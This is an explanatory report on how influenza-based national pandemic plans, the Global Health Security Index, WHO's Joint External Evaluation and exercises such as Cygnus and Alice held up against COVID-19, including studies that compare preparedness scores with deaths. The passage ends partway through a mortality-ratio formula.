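# How national pandemic preparedness plans fared when COVID-19 struck

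## What pandemic plans and preparedness scores looked like before 2020

A pandemic plan is a government document that sets out who makes decisions, what to stockpile and which measures to take at each stage of a worldwide epidemic. By 2019 most governments had one. Nearly all of these plans were influenza-based, meaning that their assumptions about spread, severity and treatment came from influenza. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, began to see patients with pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2. The disease it causes, COVID-19, reached almost every country within months, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, called it a pandemic on 11 March 2020.

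COVID-19 was the first severe test of two decades of pandemic planning and of the newer preparedness scores. In October 2019, about two months before the first known cases, two American institutions published the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), which ranks 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Researchers, public inquiries and governments have argued since then about how well the plans and scores performed. Pandemic planners had to decide how much detail to write down years before a crisis that nobody had seen, and the same question now arises for emergencies caused by artificial intelligence.

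### What a plan contained

Sambala, Kanyenda and colleagues (2018), in *Pandemic influenza preparedness in the WHO African region*, graded 35 national plans against a checklist of what a complete plan should contain, made up of 61 yes-or-no items. Sixteen items concern general preparation, such as a command structure and arrangements to keep essential services running. The rest cover coordination with other bodies (5), communication with the public (8), surveillance (7), prevention and containment (10), the investigation and treatment of cases (10) and ethics (5).

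The rest of a pandemic plan depends on its planning assumptions, which are estimates for a virus that does not exist yet. HHS, the US health department, put them ahead of the response doctrine, key actions and agency duties in the plan it released in November 2005. CIDRAP's *HHS releases new pandemic flu plan*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the plan's two scenarios. In both, about 90 million Americans fall ill and half of them seek medical care. The moderate scenario has 865,000 hospital cases and 209,000 deaths, or roughly 2 deaths per 1,000 sick people. The severe one has 9.9 million hospital cases and 1.9 million deaths, or about 21 per 1,000. Neither estimate includes the possible effects of vaccines and antiviral drugs. The planners also assumed that each patient would infect two others, that an outbreak in any one community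 would last six to eight weeks, and that there would be at least two waves. In a severe pandemic, they expected up to 40% of workers to be absent in the peak weeks.

A trigger is an event that moves a country from one stage of its plan to the next. Many governments took their triggers from WHO, whose 2005 scale had six phases; 22 of the 35 African plans followed WHO's phases. Ireland's Health Protection Surveillance Centre (HPSC) reproduced the 2005 scale and subdivided it according to whether Ireland had cases or close travel and trade links with a country that did. In phase 1, laboratories have found no new influenza subtype in humans. In phase 2, an animal subtype poses a substantial risk of human disease. Phase 3 begins when people catch a new subtype but rarely or never pass it on, and phases 4 to 6 cover its growing ability to spread from person to person. The phases are defined by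 influenza, so read literally, the scale would have stayed at phase 1 during a coronavirus pandemic.

Pandemic plans also cover drugs and vaccines, and non-pharmaceutical measures such as distancing, border closure, testing and isolation. *Pandemic influenza preparedness in WHO Member States* (WHO, 2019) reports on a 2018 survey of all 194 member states, 104 of which responded. Of these, 81 had a plan that specified the use of a pandemic vaccine and 70 had a strategy for antiviral drugs, but only 34 had included social distancing in their plans. Yet 92 reported laws or regulations covering measures such as quarantine, school closure and the postponement of mass gatherings, so at least 58 had a legal basis for such measures but no distancing measure in a plan.

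These answers are self-reported and come from just over half the membership. Sambala and colleagues asked a different question and got a more positive result. They found non-pharmaceutical measures in 26 of the 35 plans they examined, although they counted anything from hygiene and protective equipment to quarantine.

In the survey, 81 countries planned to use a pandemic vaccine, but only 31 had contracts with manufacturers, and 34 had no mechanism for obtaining one. Of the 35 African plans, only 2 mentioned agreements with drug companies.

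The plans usually covered the chain of command better than other topics. Sambala and colleagues found a national command structure in 25 of the 35 plans, though only 8 extended it to the health services. Only 14 plans stated their assumptions, 13 could be adjusted for a milder or more severe pandemic, and 4 described how the measures would end. The average plan satisfied 36% of the checklist, with scores from 5% in Côte d'Ivoire to 79% in South Africa. These scores overstate how complete the plans were, since the graders gave a full point even for an item that a plan described only in part.

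### Why the plans assumed influenza

Influenza pandemics have occurred every 10 to 50 years since the sixteenth century, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response* (2009). Sambala and colleagues cite an estimate that the 1918 pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed between one and four million. From the late 1990s, planners were particularly worried about H5N1, a bird influenza that seldom infected people but killed about half of those known to have caught it. A few mutations might have let it spread between humans. The United States published a draft pandemic plan in 2004, while H5N1 was circulating in Asia, and the final version in 2005.

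Planners also had more tools for influenza than for any other candidate pathogen. *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*, an integrative review, points to the global surveillance network that has tracked influenza since the early 1950s. Manufacturers made a new influenza vaccine every year, and governments could buy and store antiviral drugs. Planners could therefore be concrete about influenza, but could write little beyond general principles for an unknown virus.

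WHO issued its first guidance on influenza planning in 1999, giving governments a template, and revised it in 2005 and 2009. By 2009, it was describing antiviral stockpiles as "now a reality". WHO also passed a resolution on pandemic preparedness in April 2005, and many African governments drafted their plans over the next two years. By 2006, *Priority Setting for Pandemic Influenza* had reviewed 45 national plans, covering about 3.8 billion people, or two-thirds of the world's population. By 2018, 92 of the 104 governments in WHO's survey had an influenza plan.

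The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 was milder than planners had feared, which may have set back planning. A review committee declared in 2011 that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic", according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza*. But of the 92 plans in the 2018 survey, 44 had not changed since before the 2009 pandemic. At the start of 2019, fewer than one in three countries in WHO's European region had revised their plans. The British plan in force when COVID-19 arrived was an influenza strategy from 2011.

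SARS, in 2002 and 2003, and MERS, from 2012, had already shown that coronaviruses could cause severe disease, but neither became a pandemic. SARS patients were most infectious some days after they fell ill, so hospitals and health departments could stop it by finding and isolating the sick. That success probably encouraged planners to see coronaviruses as something a country could contain and influenza as the disease that would spread everywhere. The focus on influenza has persisted since COVID-19. *Pandemic Preparedness*, a review of plans in the Americas up to 2024, examined the most recent plan from each of 35 countries and found that 29 were specific to influenza, 5 to COVID-19, and 1 to no particular pathogen.

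Betting on influenza was reasonable, given the record. The costlier choice was to write triggers, stockpiles and measures that fitted nothing else.

### Where SARS-CoV-2 differed

Influenza and SARS-CoV-2 both spread through the air from person to person. Early estimates suggested that each SARS-CoV-2 patient infected between two and three others, slightly more than the two that US planners had assumed for influenza. The important differences were in timing, who fell seriously ill, and what medicine could offer. The table's influenza column uses the US planners' 2005 assumptions, the six-month vaccine benchmark in the African checklist, and the range that CDC, the US disease control agency, gives for incubation (the time from infection to first symptoms).

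| Trait | Pandemic influenza | SARS-CoV-2, original strain | Planning assumption it upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubation period | About 2 days, range 1 to 4 | About 5 days, occasionally up to 14 | Cases follow each other too quickly for tracing and quarantine to achieve much |
| Spread before symptoms | Half a day to a day | Two days or more; some carriers never feel ill | If sick people stay at home, most of the spread stops |
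| Severity by age | Varies: young adults in 1918, usually infants and the old | Rises steeply with age; children seldom seriously ill | Schools are the first place to act |
| Existing drugs | Antivirals, already in stockpiles | None with a proven benefit until June 2020 | Stored drugs can treat patients from the first week |
| Time to a vaccine | About 6 months, by an established process | 11 months from published genome to first authorisation after a large trial | Other measures need only fill a gap of known length |

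Influenza passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves health workers almost no time to find a patient's contacts before those contacts infect others. Planners therefore tended to reserve contact tracing for the first days of a pandemic. SARS-CoV-2 took closer to five or six days, which made tracing and quarantine more worthwhile than an influenza-based plan would suggest. Its longer incubation period also meant that a traveller could pass an airport health check and fall ill a week later.

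Mass testing, which the plans had treated as secondary, became more valuable because SARS-CoV-2 spread before symptoms appeared. Once influenza is common, doctors can treat it based on symptoms. But many people spreading SARS-CoV-2 did not know they had it, so governments that wanted to find them needed far more laboratory capacity than ordinary diagnosis requires. In WHO's survey, 61 of the 104 governments reported some plan for extra laboratory capacity in an influenza pandemic, but the survey did not include a question about how much.

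Where to act first in a pandemic depends on which age groups it affects most. In 2005, US planners expected illness to be most common among schoolchildren, at 40%, and to decline with age, which made closing schools a natural response. COVID-19 did the most harm to old people, and in many countries to care home residents in particular.

The lack of drugs and the uncertainty about a vaccine undermined the plans' reasoning most. A plan based on influenza could aim to reduce the harm from an epidemic without stopping its spread, because drugs would reduce the number of severe cases and a vaccine would be available after about half a year. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, regulators approved the first vaccines in September, five months after the virus was detected. But as of January 2020 no regulator had ever licensed a vaccine against a human coronavirus, so a government that asked people to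 stay apart until one arrived could not tell them how long that would take or whether it would happen at all.

Much of what the plans contained was not specific to influenza. Command structures, arrangements for extra hospital staff (which 70 of the 104 governments surveyed had), telephone helplines and lists of hospitals are useful against any respiratory virus. How much of an influenza plan a country could reuse for COVID-19 depended partly on how much of it consisted of such general measures.

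### How the GHS Index turned capacity into a number

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index was an attempt to measure countries' wider capacity, not just whether they had a written plan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, led the work with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the Economist Intelligence Unit did the research. *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) groups 140 questions into 85 subindicators, then 34 indicators and finally 6 categories: prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the general risk environment.

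Researchers answered the questions from public sources alone, such as laws, government websites and WHO reports. Most of the questions that called for a judgement were yes-or-no, worth 1 or 0. Some had more steps. On access to dangerous pathogens, for instance, a country earned 3 points if it required drug tests, background checks and psychological tests of laboratory staff, and 1 point if it required only one of them. To put such different scales on a common footing, the team normalised each value *x*:

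normalised value = (*x* − lowest value of any country) / (highest value of any country − lowest value of any country)

Scores are scaled so that the worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 100. If countries' points on staff checks ranged from 0 to 3, a country with 1 point would score 33.3. A score of 100 is therefore the top of the scale, and the publishers state explicitly that it does not mean perfect health security.

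A panel of 21 experts then set weights for the indicators within each category and for the six categories. The overall score is the weighted sum. For the United States in 2019 the last step looks like this:

| Category | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 83.1 | 16.3% | 13.5 |
| Detection and reporting | 98.2 | 19.2% | 18.9 |
| Rapid response | 79.7 | 19.2% | 15.3 |
| Health system | 73.8 | 16.7% | 12.3 |
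| International norms | 85.3 | 15.8% | 13.5 |
| Risk environment | 78.2 | 12.8% | 10.0 |
| Total | | 100% | 83.5 |

The same arithmetic shows how little a pandemic plan counted for. Emergency planning made up 15.7% of the rapid response category, which itself made up 19.2% of the whole, and 0.157 × 0.192 is about 0.03. A country with a flawless plan and a country with none differed by 3 points out of 100 on that account. GHS Index's *United States* profile shows a score of 100 for planning, against a world average of 16.9, and a score of 0 for exercising the plan. That zero cost the country 2.6 points. (The exercise indicator covered simulations under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that binds states to report and control outbreaks, so a zero did not prove that a country never rehearsed.)

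The United States came first overall with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The Netherlands, Australia and Canada followed at about 75, and Thailand, sixth with 73.2, was the only middle-income country in the top tier. South Korea ranked 9th, Norway 16th, New Zealand 35th and China 51st. The average score was 40.2 across all countries and 51.9 among the 60 high-income countries. Health systems were the weakest category, with an average of 26.4. Although the United States ranked first overall, it was in the bottom tier for access to healthcare because it did not guarantee universal coverage and patients paid a lot out of pocket.

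The Global Health Security Index ranked countries, but its publishers tried to keep readers from taking a high rank as proof of readiness. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) opens with the warning that "no country is fully prepared to handle an epidemic or pandemic".

The publishers also acknowledged that, because they relied on public documents, a country could have a capacity, publish nothing about it and score zero. The Economist Intelligence Unit sent its draft findings to all 195 governments for correction, and 16 replied. Cameron and colleagues compared the scores with several outside measures. The strongest correlation, 0.78 (where 1 would be a perfect match), was with a United Nations index of how well governments provide services online. The correlation with income per person was 0.44. They thought the first result was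 probably an effect of their method, since governments that put more online leave more evidence to find. The score therefore partly measures how much a government publishes, which may go with good administration but does not itself control an outbreak.

The 2021 edition shows what the designers thought they had missed. Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) lists 171 questions, with a new indicator for contact tracing and a new heading for planning non-pharmaceutical measures. It weights all six categories equally, on the grounds that experts no longer knew which mattered most. It also cautions against reading the Index as a prediction. By then, researchers had begun comparing the scores with COVID-19 deaths. GHS Index's *Global preparedness* reports an average of 38.9, essentially unchanged from 2019 once the team had rescored the older data by the new method. A separate index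 for Africa followed in July 2026. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa's Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) reports an average of 41.5 across 54 countries, nearly 30% higher than five years earlier.

### The Joint External Evaluation

WHO's own instrument was the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary review that scores a country's core outbreak capacities. It grew out of the 2014 to 2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed at least 10,000 people and showed how little was known about individual countries' capacities. A government first assesses itself. A team of foreign experts then visits, questions officials and agrees with them on a score from 1 to 5 for each capacity, such as laboratories or emergency operations.

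JEE evaluators can see things that never appear on a website, which is the JEE's main advantage over the GHS Index. But a government has to invite them and has a say in the result. By 2019, 45% of countries had completed and published a JEE or its forerunner. The two instruments are not independent, because the GHS Index researchers drew on published JEE reports and gave countries credit for having one. If both track an outcome, or both fail to, that is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

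### How to count the deaths

How well plans or scores held up against COVID-19 can depend on how one measures the harm to each country. The simplest measure is recorded deaths, the number a country officially attributes to the disease, which depends on how many people the country tests and how doctors fill in death certificates. Such counts can be far too low. For the 2009 pandemic, Sambala and colleagues give a worldwide toll of 18,156, close to the number of laboratory-confirmed deaths, whereas WHO's European office cites an estimate of up to 575,000, about thirty times as many. Countries with good laboratories tend to find more of their deaths, and good laboratories also raise a preparedness score. Comparing recorded deaths can therefore make well-prepared countries look worse than they were.

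Excess mortality avoids most of these problems. It is the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected without a pandemic. If a country would normally have had 100,000 deaths in a year and had 112,000, its excess is 12,000, or 12%, regardless of the causes recorded on death certificates. The figure includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it falls when lockdowns prevent other deaths, such as those from traffic or seasonal influenza. But statisticians have to estimate the expected number from earlier years, and different methods give different baselines. Many poorer countries also do not register all deaths, so their excess has to be estimated with a model.

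Neither count adjusts for age, which matters a great deal with COVID-19. Suppose the disease kills 1 in 10,000 people under 65 and 1 in 100 people over 65 in two imaginary countries, where people over 65 make up 5% and 20% of the population. The younger country loses about 60 people per 100,000 and the older one 208, although the risk at any given age is the same in both. Age standardisation removes this difference by applying each country's age-specific death rates to one common population. If 10% of that population is over 65, both countries have a standardised rate of 109 per 100,000. Rich countries tend to have both older populations and higher preparedness scores, so comparing unstandardised rates will make preparedness look less effective than it is.

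## What rehearsals showed before COVID-19

In a preparedness exercise, officials respond to an invented emergency using their real plans, powers and supplies. Some exercises are table-top discussions, in which participants talk through a scenario in one room. In a command post exercise, they work from their usual desks and communicate by phone and email, as they would in a crisis. Findings from exercises held before COVID-19 are useful evidence because the people who wrote them did not know the pandemic was coming.

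*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, lists 13 major exercises that the country held between 2003 and 2018. Five of them featured a coronavirus, either SARS or MERS, so British officials had thought about such viruses even though their main plan was for influenza.

### Exercise Cygnus: an influenza pandemic at its peak

Cygnus was a three-day command post exercise in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health services, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, the regional groups through which councils, hospitals and emergency services coordinate. The scenario began in the seventh week of a "swan flu" pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine, but it had not arrived. Ministers and officials held four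 simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official evaluation, describes what went wrong. As hospitals filled up, health officials proposed rationing care across the whole population according to who was likely to benefit, but they had no plan for explaining this to the public. They also wanted to discharge patients into social care, but nobody could work out how many places there were because private companies owned much of the capacity. Local plans for handling the dead were inadequate for the number of deaths. Local commanders worked from at least three sets of figures, all derived from the same data. Their reports to London ranged from "under control" to "near catastrophic", while health officials told the simulated public that the country was well prepared.

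The evaluators thought the command structure was sound, but they judged Britain's plans, policies and capability "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Their 22 lessons included finding ways to expand social care, drafting emergency legislation, and studying the effects of closing schools.

In February 2017, a committee of ministers agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and more radical ways of controlling transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took over the work the next month, but Hallett found that its work plan left out all three. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. By January 2020, officials had finished a draft pandemic law and some work on excess deaths, but had not finished planning for extra capacity in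 hospitals and social care.

In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* gives a more favourable account, in which the government accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. Both accounts can be true, since the government could have acted on every recommendation without completing the work in three years.

### Exercise Alice: a coronavirus outbreak at its start

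Eight months before Cygnus, officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease much closer to COVID-19, in Exercise Alice. England's chief medical officer commissioned the exercise because of the recent MERS outbreak in South Korea, according to her letter to the participants (Davies, 2016). It was a one-day table-top exercise with 32 participants from the health department, NHS England and Public Health England. One of them was Chris Whitty, who had become chief medical officer by the time COVID-19 arrived.

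In the scenario, 60 travellers return from Saudi Arabia apparently healthy. Ten days later, three of them go to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016), the most controversial question was how to restrict the movement of people who might be infected. Participants disagreed about whether isolation should be voluntary, whether the state had the legal power to hold people, and whether to use hotels, as South Korea had. They did not settle the matter, and a plan comparing the options was one of the 12 actions they requested. The table compares the most relevant actions with what Hallett found.

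| What Alice's participants asked for | Position when COVID-19 arrived |
|---|---|
| A MERS testing procedure, with a plan to scale up capacity | Public Health England had taken no steps to expand laboratory capacity in a surge |
| A plan for taking samples in the community, and a live database of contacts | Contact tracing could handle only small numbers; governments had to build mass systems from scratch |
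| A comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation | Not completed; the health department had also suspended a study of quarantine in East Asia |
| A briefing on South Korea's outbreak, including screening at ports of entry | Not completed; ministers had no framework for weighing up border measures |

The health department was responsible for assigning each action to someone, but never did. Its most senior official told the inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of the actions. When asked for details of each action, UKHSA (2023), the agency that inherited Public Health England's work on infectious disease, replied that it "partially holds" the information. Ministers seem to have first received the Alice report in December 2020, after a freedom of information request. The association that represents local councils learned of the exercise in 2022.

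It is hard to say how much difference the 12 actions would have made. A system designed for 650 contacts would have been overwhelmed by March 2020. But officials would have settled some of the legal questions about quarantine and had a contact database to expand. The health department concluded in September 2020 that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had understood the Asian responses better.

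### Crimson Contagion and Event 201

The US health department, HHS, ran an influenza exercise called Crimson Contagion in 2019. City of Chicago (2019) lists four stages: an internal HHS discussion in January, a Chicago and Illinois exercise in April, a federal seminar in May and the main exercise from 13 to 16 August. In *Pandemic Data for HHS's Crimson Contagion Exercise*, IEM, the contractor that supplied the simulated case data, calls it the department's most extensive functional exercise ever, with 12 states taking part.

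In the scenario, tourists bring a new influenza virus back from China, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days later, with forecasts of 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead. According to a summary of the October 2019 draft findings on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the federal government lacked the money to respond to a severe pandemic, participants were unsure which agency did what, and HHS had trouble getting accurate information to hospitals.

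The final version, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. HuffPost, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the administration had done little about many of the lessons. This criticism is weaker than the one against Britain, because American officials had five months between the exercise and the virus, too little time to change laws or budgets, while British officials had more than three years.

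Event 201 was a public table-top exercise held in New York on 18 October 2019. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which also helped to produce the GHS Index, organised it with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Axios' *What pandemic prep experts have learned from this coronavirus so far* (2020) recounts how fifteen leaders from government and business dealt with a fictional coronavirus called CAPS, which had killed 65 million people by the end of the scenario. The organisers published seven recommendations on 17 January 2020. A week later, they had to explain in the Center's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that they had not predicted the outbreak in China.

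The scenario matched what followed well, but the players could not commit any government to anything. In *Johns Hopkins initiative hopes to better prepare for pandemics*, Eric Toner of the Johns Hopkins center described such exercises to Contagion as "primarily educational tools".

### What an exercise cannot show

The designers of an exercise choose the pathogen and when in the outbreak play begins. Cygnus began in week seven and Crimson Contagion on day 47, when the imaginary virus was already widespread. Players could therefore practise rationing care but not containing the first cases. Alice began with the first patients but stopped at 50 cases.

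British officials had rehearsed a small coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice and an enormous influenza epidemic in Exercise Cygnus, but nothing in between. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England looked at the two exercises together and asked how the country might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. No British exercise before 2020 included mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown.

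The choice of pathogen in these exercises probably mattered less than the point at which they started. Most of what failed in Cygnus (social care, the handling of the dead, the flow of information) would have failed with any severe respiratory virus. Alice rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak, but no one built a tracing system as a result.

Exercises can also make participants look better prepared than they are. The eight of the 42 resilience forums that took part in Cygnus knew the date months ahead, and most revised and rehearsed their plans beforehand. The evaluators also noted that players had to guess how the public would react and had no rolling news coverage to respond to. A three-day exercise cannot reproduce the exhaustion of staff in a second or third wave.

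Reports written after exercises are also uneven evidence. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that American agencies have no standard way of conducting such reviews, and that worries about legal liability discourage frank ones. After Exercise Alice, 21 of the 32 participants returned feedback forms, and all 21 agreed that it had achieved its aim. Their answers show how useful they found the day, but are weak evidence of whether England could have handled MERS.

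### Why so little followed

In June 2003, officials in England and Wales rehearsed a SARS outbreak in Exercise Shipshape. They identified a need for better contact tracing and quarantine, border health checks, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes. Participants in later exercises, up to and including Alice and Cygnus, kept reporting the same gaps.

Several witnesses told the inquiry that the delay was caused by Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work in 2018 and 2019. This explains part of the delay, but the official in charge of civil emergency planning was already warning in August 2017 that the health department had not committed enough resources, and the board had missed its original deadline of early 2018. Two ministers argued that Yellowhammer also helped, because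 it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. The government had also built up its stocks of critical medicines.

Hallett also blames staff turnover, bureaucracy and secrecy. Care home providers, who might have pressed for action on social care, could not learn from the Cygnus report because the government had not shared it with them. Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018, knew about Cygnus and the board, and told the inquiry he found this "reassuring". An exercise can do harm if ministers assume that a follow-up programme means someone is fixing the problems.

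### The case for exercises

Defenders of exercises argue that the main benefit is the contacts people make. The Cygnus evaluation contains some evidence for this. Prisons had a seat on the local command groups for the first time, and one group reported "making some good contacts with the prison service". Public Health England's staff in the north-west later developed a workshop for all the region's prisons. Participants in Alice valued spending a day with their counterparts and clinical experts.

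Participants made these comments soon after taking part, so they do not show that the contacts were still in their jobs, or useful, in 2020. The Cygnus evaluators had found that local organisations relied on staff who remembered the 2009 influenza pandemic, and that this knowledge was disappearing. Relationships built in an exercise presumably fade too unless people repeat the exercise.

There is better evidence that an exercise can lead to action when the task is small and someone is responsible for it. In March 2015, English hospitals rehearsed the arrival of several Ebola patients at once and found that they would struggle. Soon afterwards, NHS England set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases and commissioned four new treatment centres for airborne ones. The real Ebola epidemic must have made this work more urgent. The centres had eight beds in total, which was enough for imported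 cases but too few to make a difference in a pandemic.

Hallett concluded that exercises were worth their cost and recommended holding a national one at least every three years. She asked governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six.

### Exercise Pegasus, 2025

Britain held its next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. The government announced it as the largest pandemic simulation in British history, involving every department and the devolved governments, according to Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary proceedings, *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025). The designers changed the two choices that had limited Cygnus, the pathogen and the starting point. The pathogen was a new enterovirus, from a family that usually causes mild illness but can cause meningitis and paralysis. The exercise started when the virus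 emerged on a fictional island and continued through containment to mitigation, with core days on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025).

NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes response plans organised by how a disease spreads, beginning with respiratory infection, instead of a plan for one pathogen. On 25 March 2026 the government published a new pandemic strategy, which drew on early findings from Pegasus and replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. National Health Executive, a trade magazine, reports that the strategy's commitments include better services for mass testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of laboratory supplies, and a draft law that covers different pathogens. The first two address gaps that participants in Exercise Alice had pointed out ten years earlier.

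The government has been slower to publish the findings. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that a fourth phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and that the full report would follow in the winter. The report would then appear more than a year after the last of the autumn exercise days, although the government could argue that Hallett's three months start only when the recovery phase ends.

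## Did preparedness scores predict deaths? Comparisons between countries

The GHS Index scored nearly every government, while exercises tested only a handful. It appeared before doctors had recognised COVID-19, so researchers could check whether countries with higher scores went on to lose fewer people. Most began with a correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. If preparedness saved lives, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths, giving a negative correlation, but the first studies found a positive one.

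### The first comparisons

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared the GHS Index and the JEE with recorded deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the JEE, which 96 countries had completed. Countries with higher scores tended to have somewhat more recorded deaths. In a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, neither score significantly predicted deaths up to 1 July. Age did, and each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a 10% higher death rate.

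They also measured how long countries took to confirm a first case after 31 December 2019. The median was 26 days for countries in the Index's top tier, 30 for the middle tier and 27 for the bottom tier. Air traffic from four large Chinese cities explained the timing far better than preparedness did. But the comparison stopped on 20 February 2020, when only 26 countries had confirmed a case, just 2 of them in the bottom tier. The medians left out any badly prepared country that had missed its first cases and so had none confirmed by then, which made them a poor measure of failure to detect the virus.

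Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 mostly rich OECD countries on cases, deaths, tests and the share of patients who had recovered as of 15 May 2020, then averaged the four ranks. The correlation between this ranking and the Index's was −0.41. Both rankings put the best country first, so the minus sign means that countries rated highly on the Index tended to do worse. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands held the top three places on the Index but came 32nd, 35th and 36th in the pandemic ranking. New Zealand came first, though it was only 35th in the world on the Index. Australia and South Korea were exceptions that did well on both.

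The recovery figures in this study are unreliable. Norway's recovery rate was 0.39% and New Zealand's was 124%, which reflects how governments kept their records. But ranking the same countries on deaths per million alone gives a correlation of about −0.40, so the result is not due to the unreliable recovery figures.

Goldschmidt's *The Global Health Security Index* (2022) lists six such studies, which used data from March to October 2020. All six found a relationship in the same direction, with coefficients between 0.31 and 0.41 where the researchers calculated one. The Independent Panel's *Monitoring Pandemic Readiness* (2025) recounts that in October 2020 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international watchdog, said that "current measures of preparedness are not predictive". The panel, which had reviewed the international response to COVID-19, made the narrower criticism that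 the Index had misjudged some important high-income countries and undervalued some poorer ones.

Some commentators still hold the 2020 view that preparedness measures were not associated with outcomes. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that studies have found no such association. It lists Vietnam, Ethiopia and Norway among the countries that ranked below the United States but fared better.

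### Undercounting, age and timing

Ethiopia is a doubtful example because many African countries recorded only a small fraction of their COVID-19 deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) divided each country's recorded deaths by an estimate of its true total for 2020 and 2021. High-income countries had recorded about 75% of their deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. For infections, the figures were 28% and 0.45%.

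Better-prepared countries also recorded deaths more completely. Among countries with similar incomes, a 10% higher score (55 instead of 50, for example) was associated with a 10.6% more complete count. Comparisons based on recorded deaths had therefore made countries with good surveillance look worse. When the researchers used estimated total deaths and adjusted for age, the relationship reversed. A 10% higher score was associated with a death rate about 16% lower 100 days after a country's first recorded death and about 10% lower after 300 days, although the margin of error at 300 days just reached zero.

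Age biases the comparison in the same direction, and Haider and colleagues had already found that it predicted deaths when the scores did not.

The epidemic also reached different countries at different times. Goldschmidt tested this with 20 European countries, chosen for their similar age structures and reasonably reliable data. In July 2020, the correlation between their Index scores and recorded death rates was +0.52. It had disappeared by the end of the year, then fell to −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021.

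The virus had spread east over 18 months in which the ages of these populations hardly changed. In July 2020, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had four of the five lowest death rates, but a year later they had four of the five highest. Slovakia, 52nd on the Index, had recorded only 5 deaths per million in the May 2020 data used by Abbey and colleagues, so it looked like a success that its rank had not predicted. Vietnam, which also looked successful early on, had few cases until April 2021 but more than 13,000 a day by that September.

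Goldschmidt concluded that there had been "a rush to judge". But by the end of 2021 his later figures also reflected vaccination, which fewer people had accepted in Bulgaria and Romania than in western Europe. Part of the −0.71 may therefore come from differences in vaccine uptake rather than in how governments handled the first year.

Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, examined all three explanations in 85 countries. They measured severity as the ratio of the death rate to the recovery rate among known patients in the first wave, which does not depend on how fast the virus spreads. Higher scores in each Index category they examined were linked to more severe disease when the categories were considered one at a time. When they analyzed many factors together, the age of the population mattered most, and an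 early epidemic also mattered. Higher scores in the Index's detection category were still linked to slightly more severe disease.

Markovic and colleagues then looked at excess deaths not attributed to COVID-19. Countries with higher scores had fewer of these, as one would expect if poorly prepared countries were missing more of their COVID-19 deaths. The researchers concluded that the paradox of prepared countries doing worse was largely a result of oversimplified analysis. Their study removes most of the evidence for that paradox, but it does not show that prepared countries did better.

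### Adjusting for age with the comparative mortality ratio

The best-known evidence that they did better comes from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths in 183 countries from January 2020 to December 2021, as estimated by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. To standardise death rates for age directly, they would have needed each country's deaths by age group, and only 22 countries had published these in enough detail. They calculated a comparative mortality ratio (CMR) instead, which requires only the number of people in each age group:

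CMR = excess deaths in the country / Σ (reference death rate in age group *i* × number of people in age group *i*)

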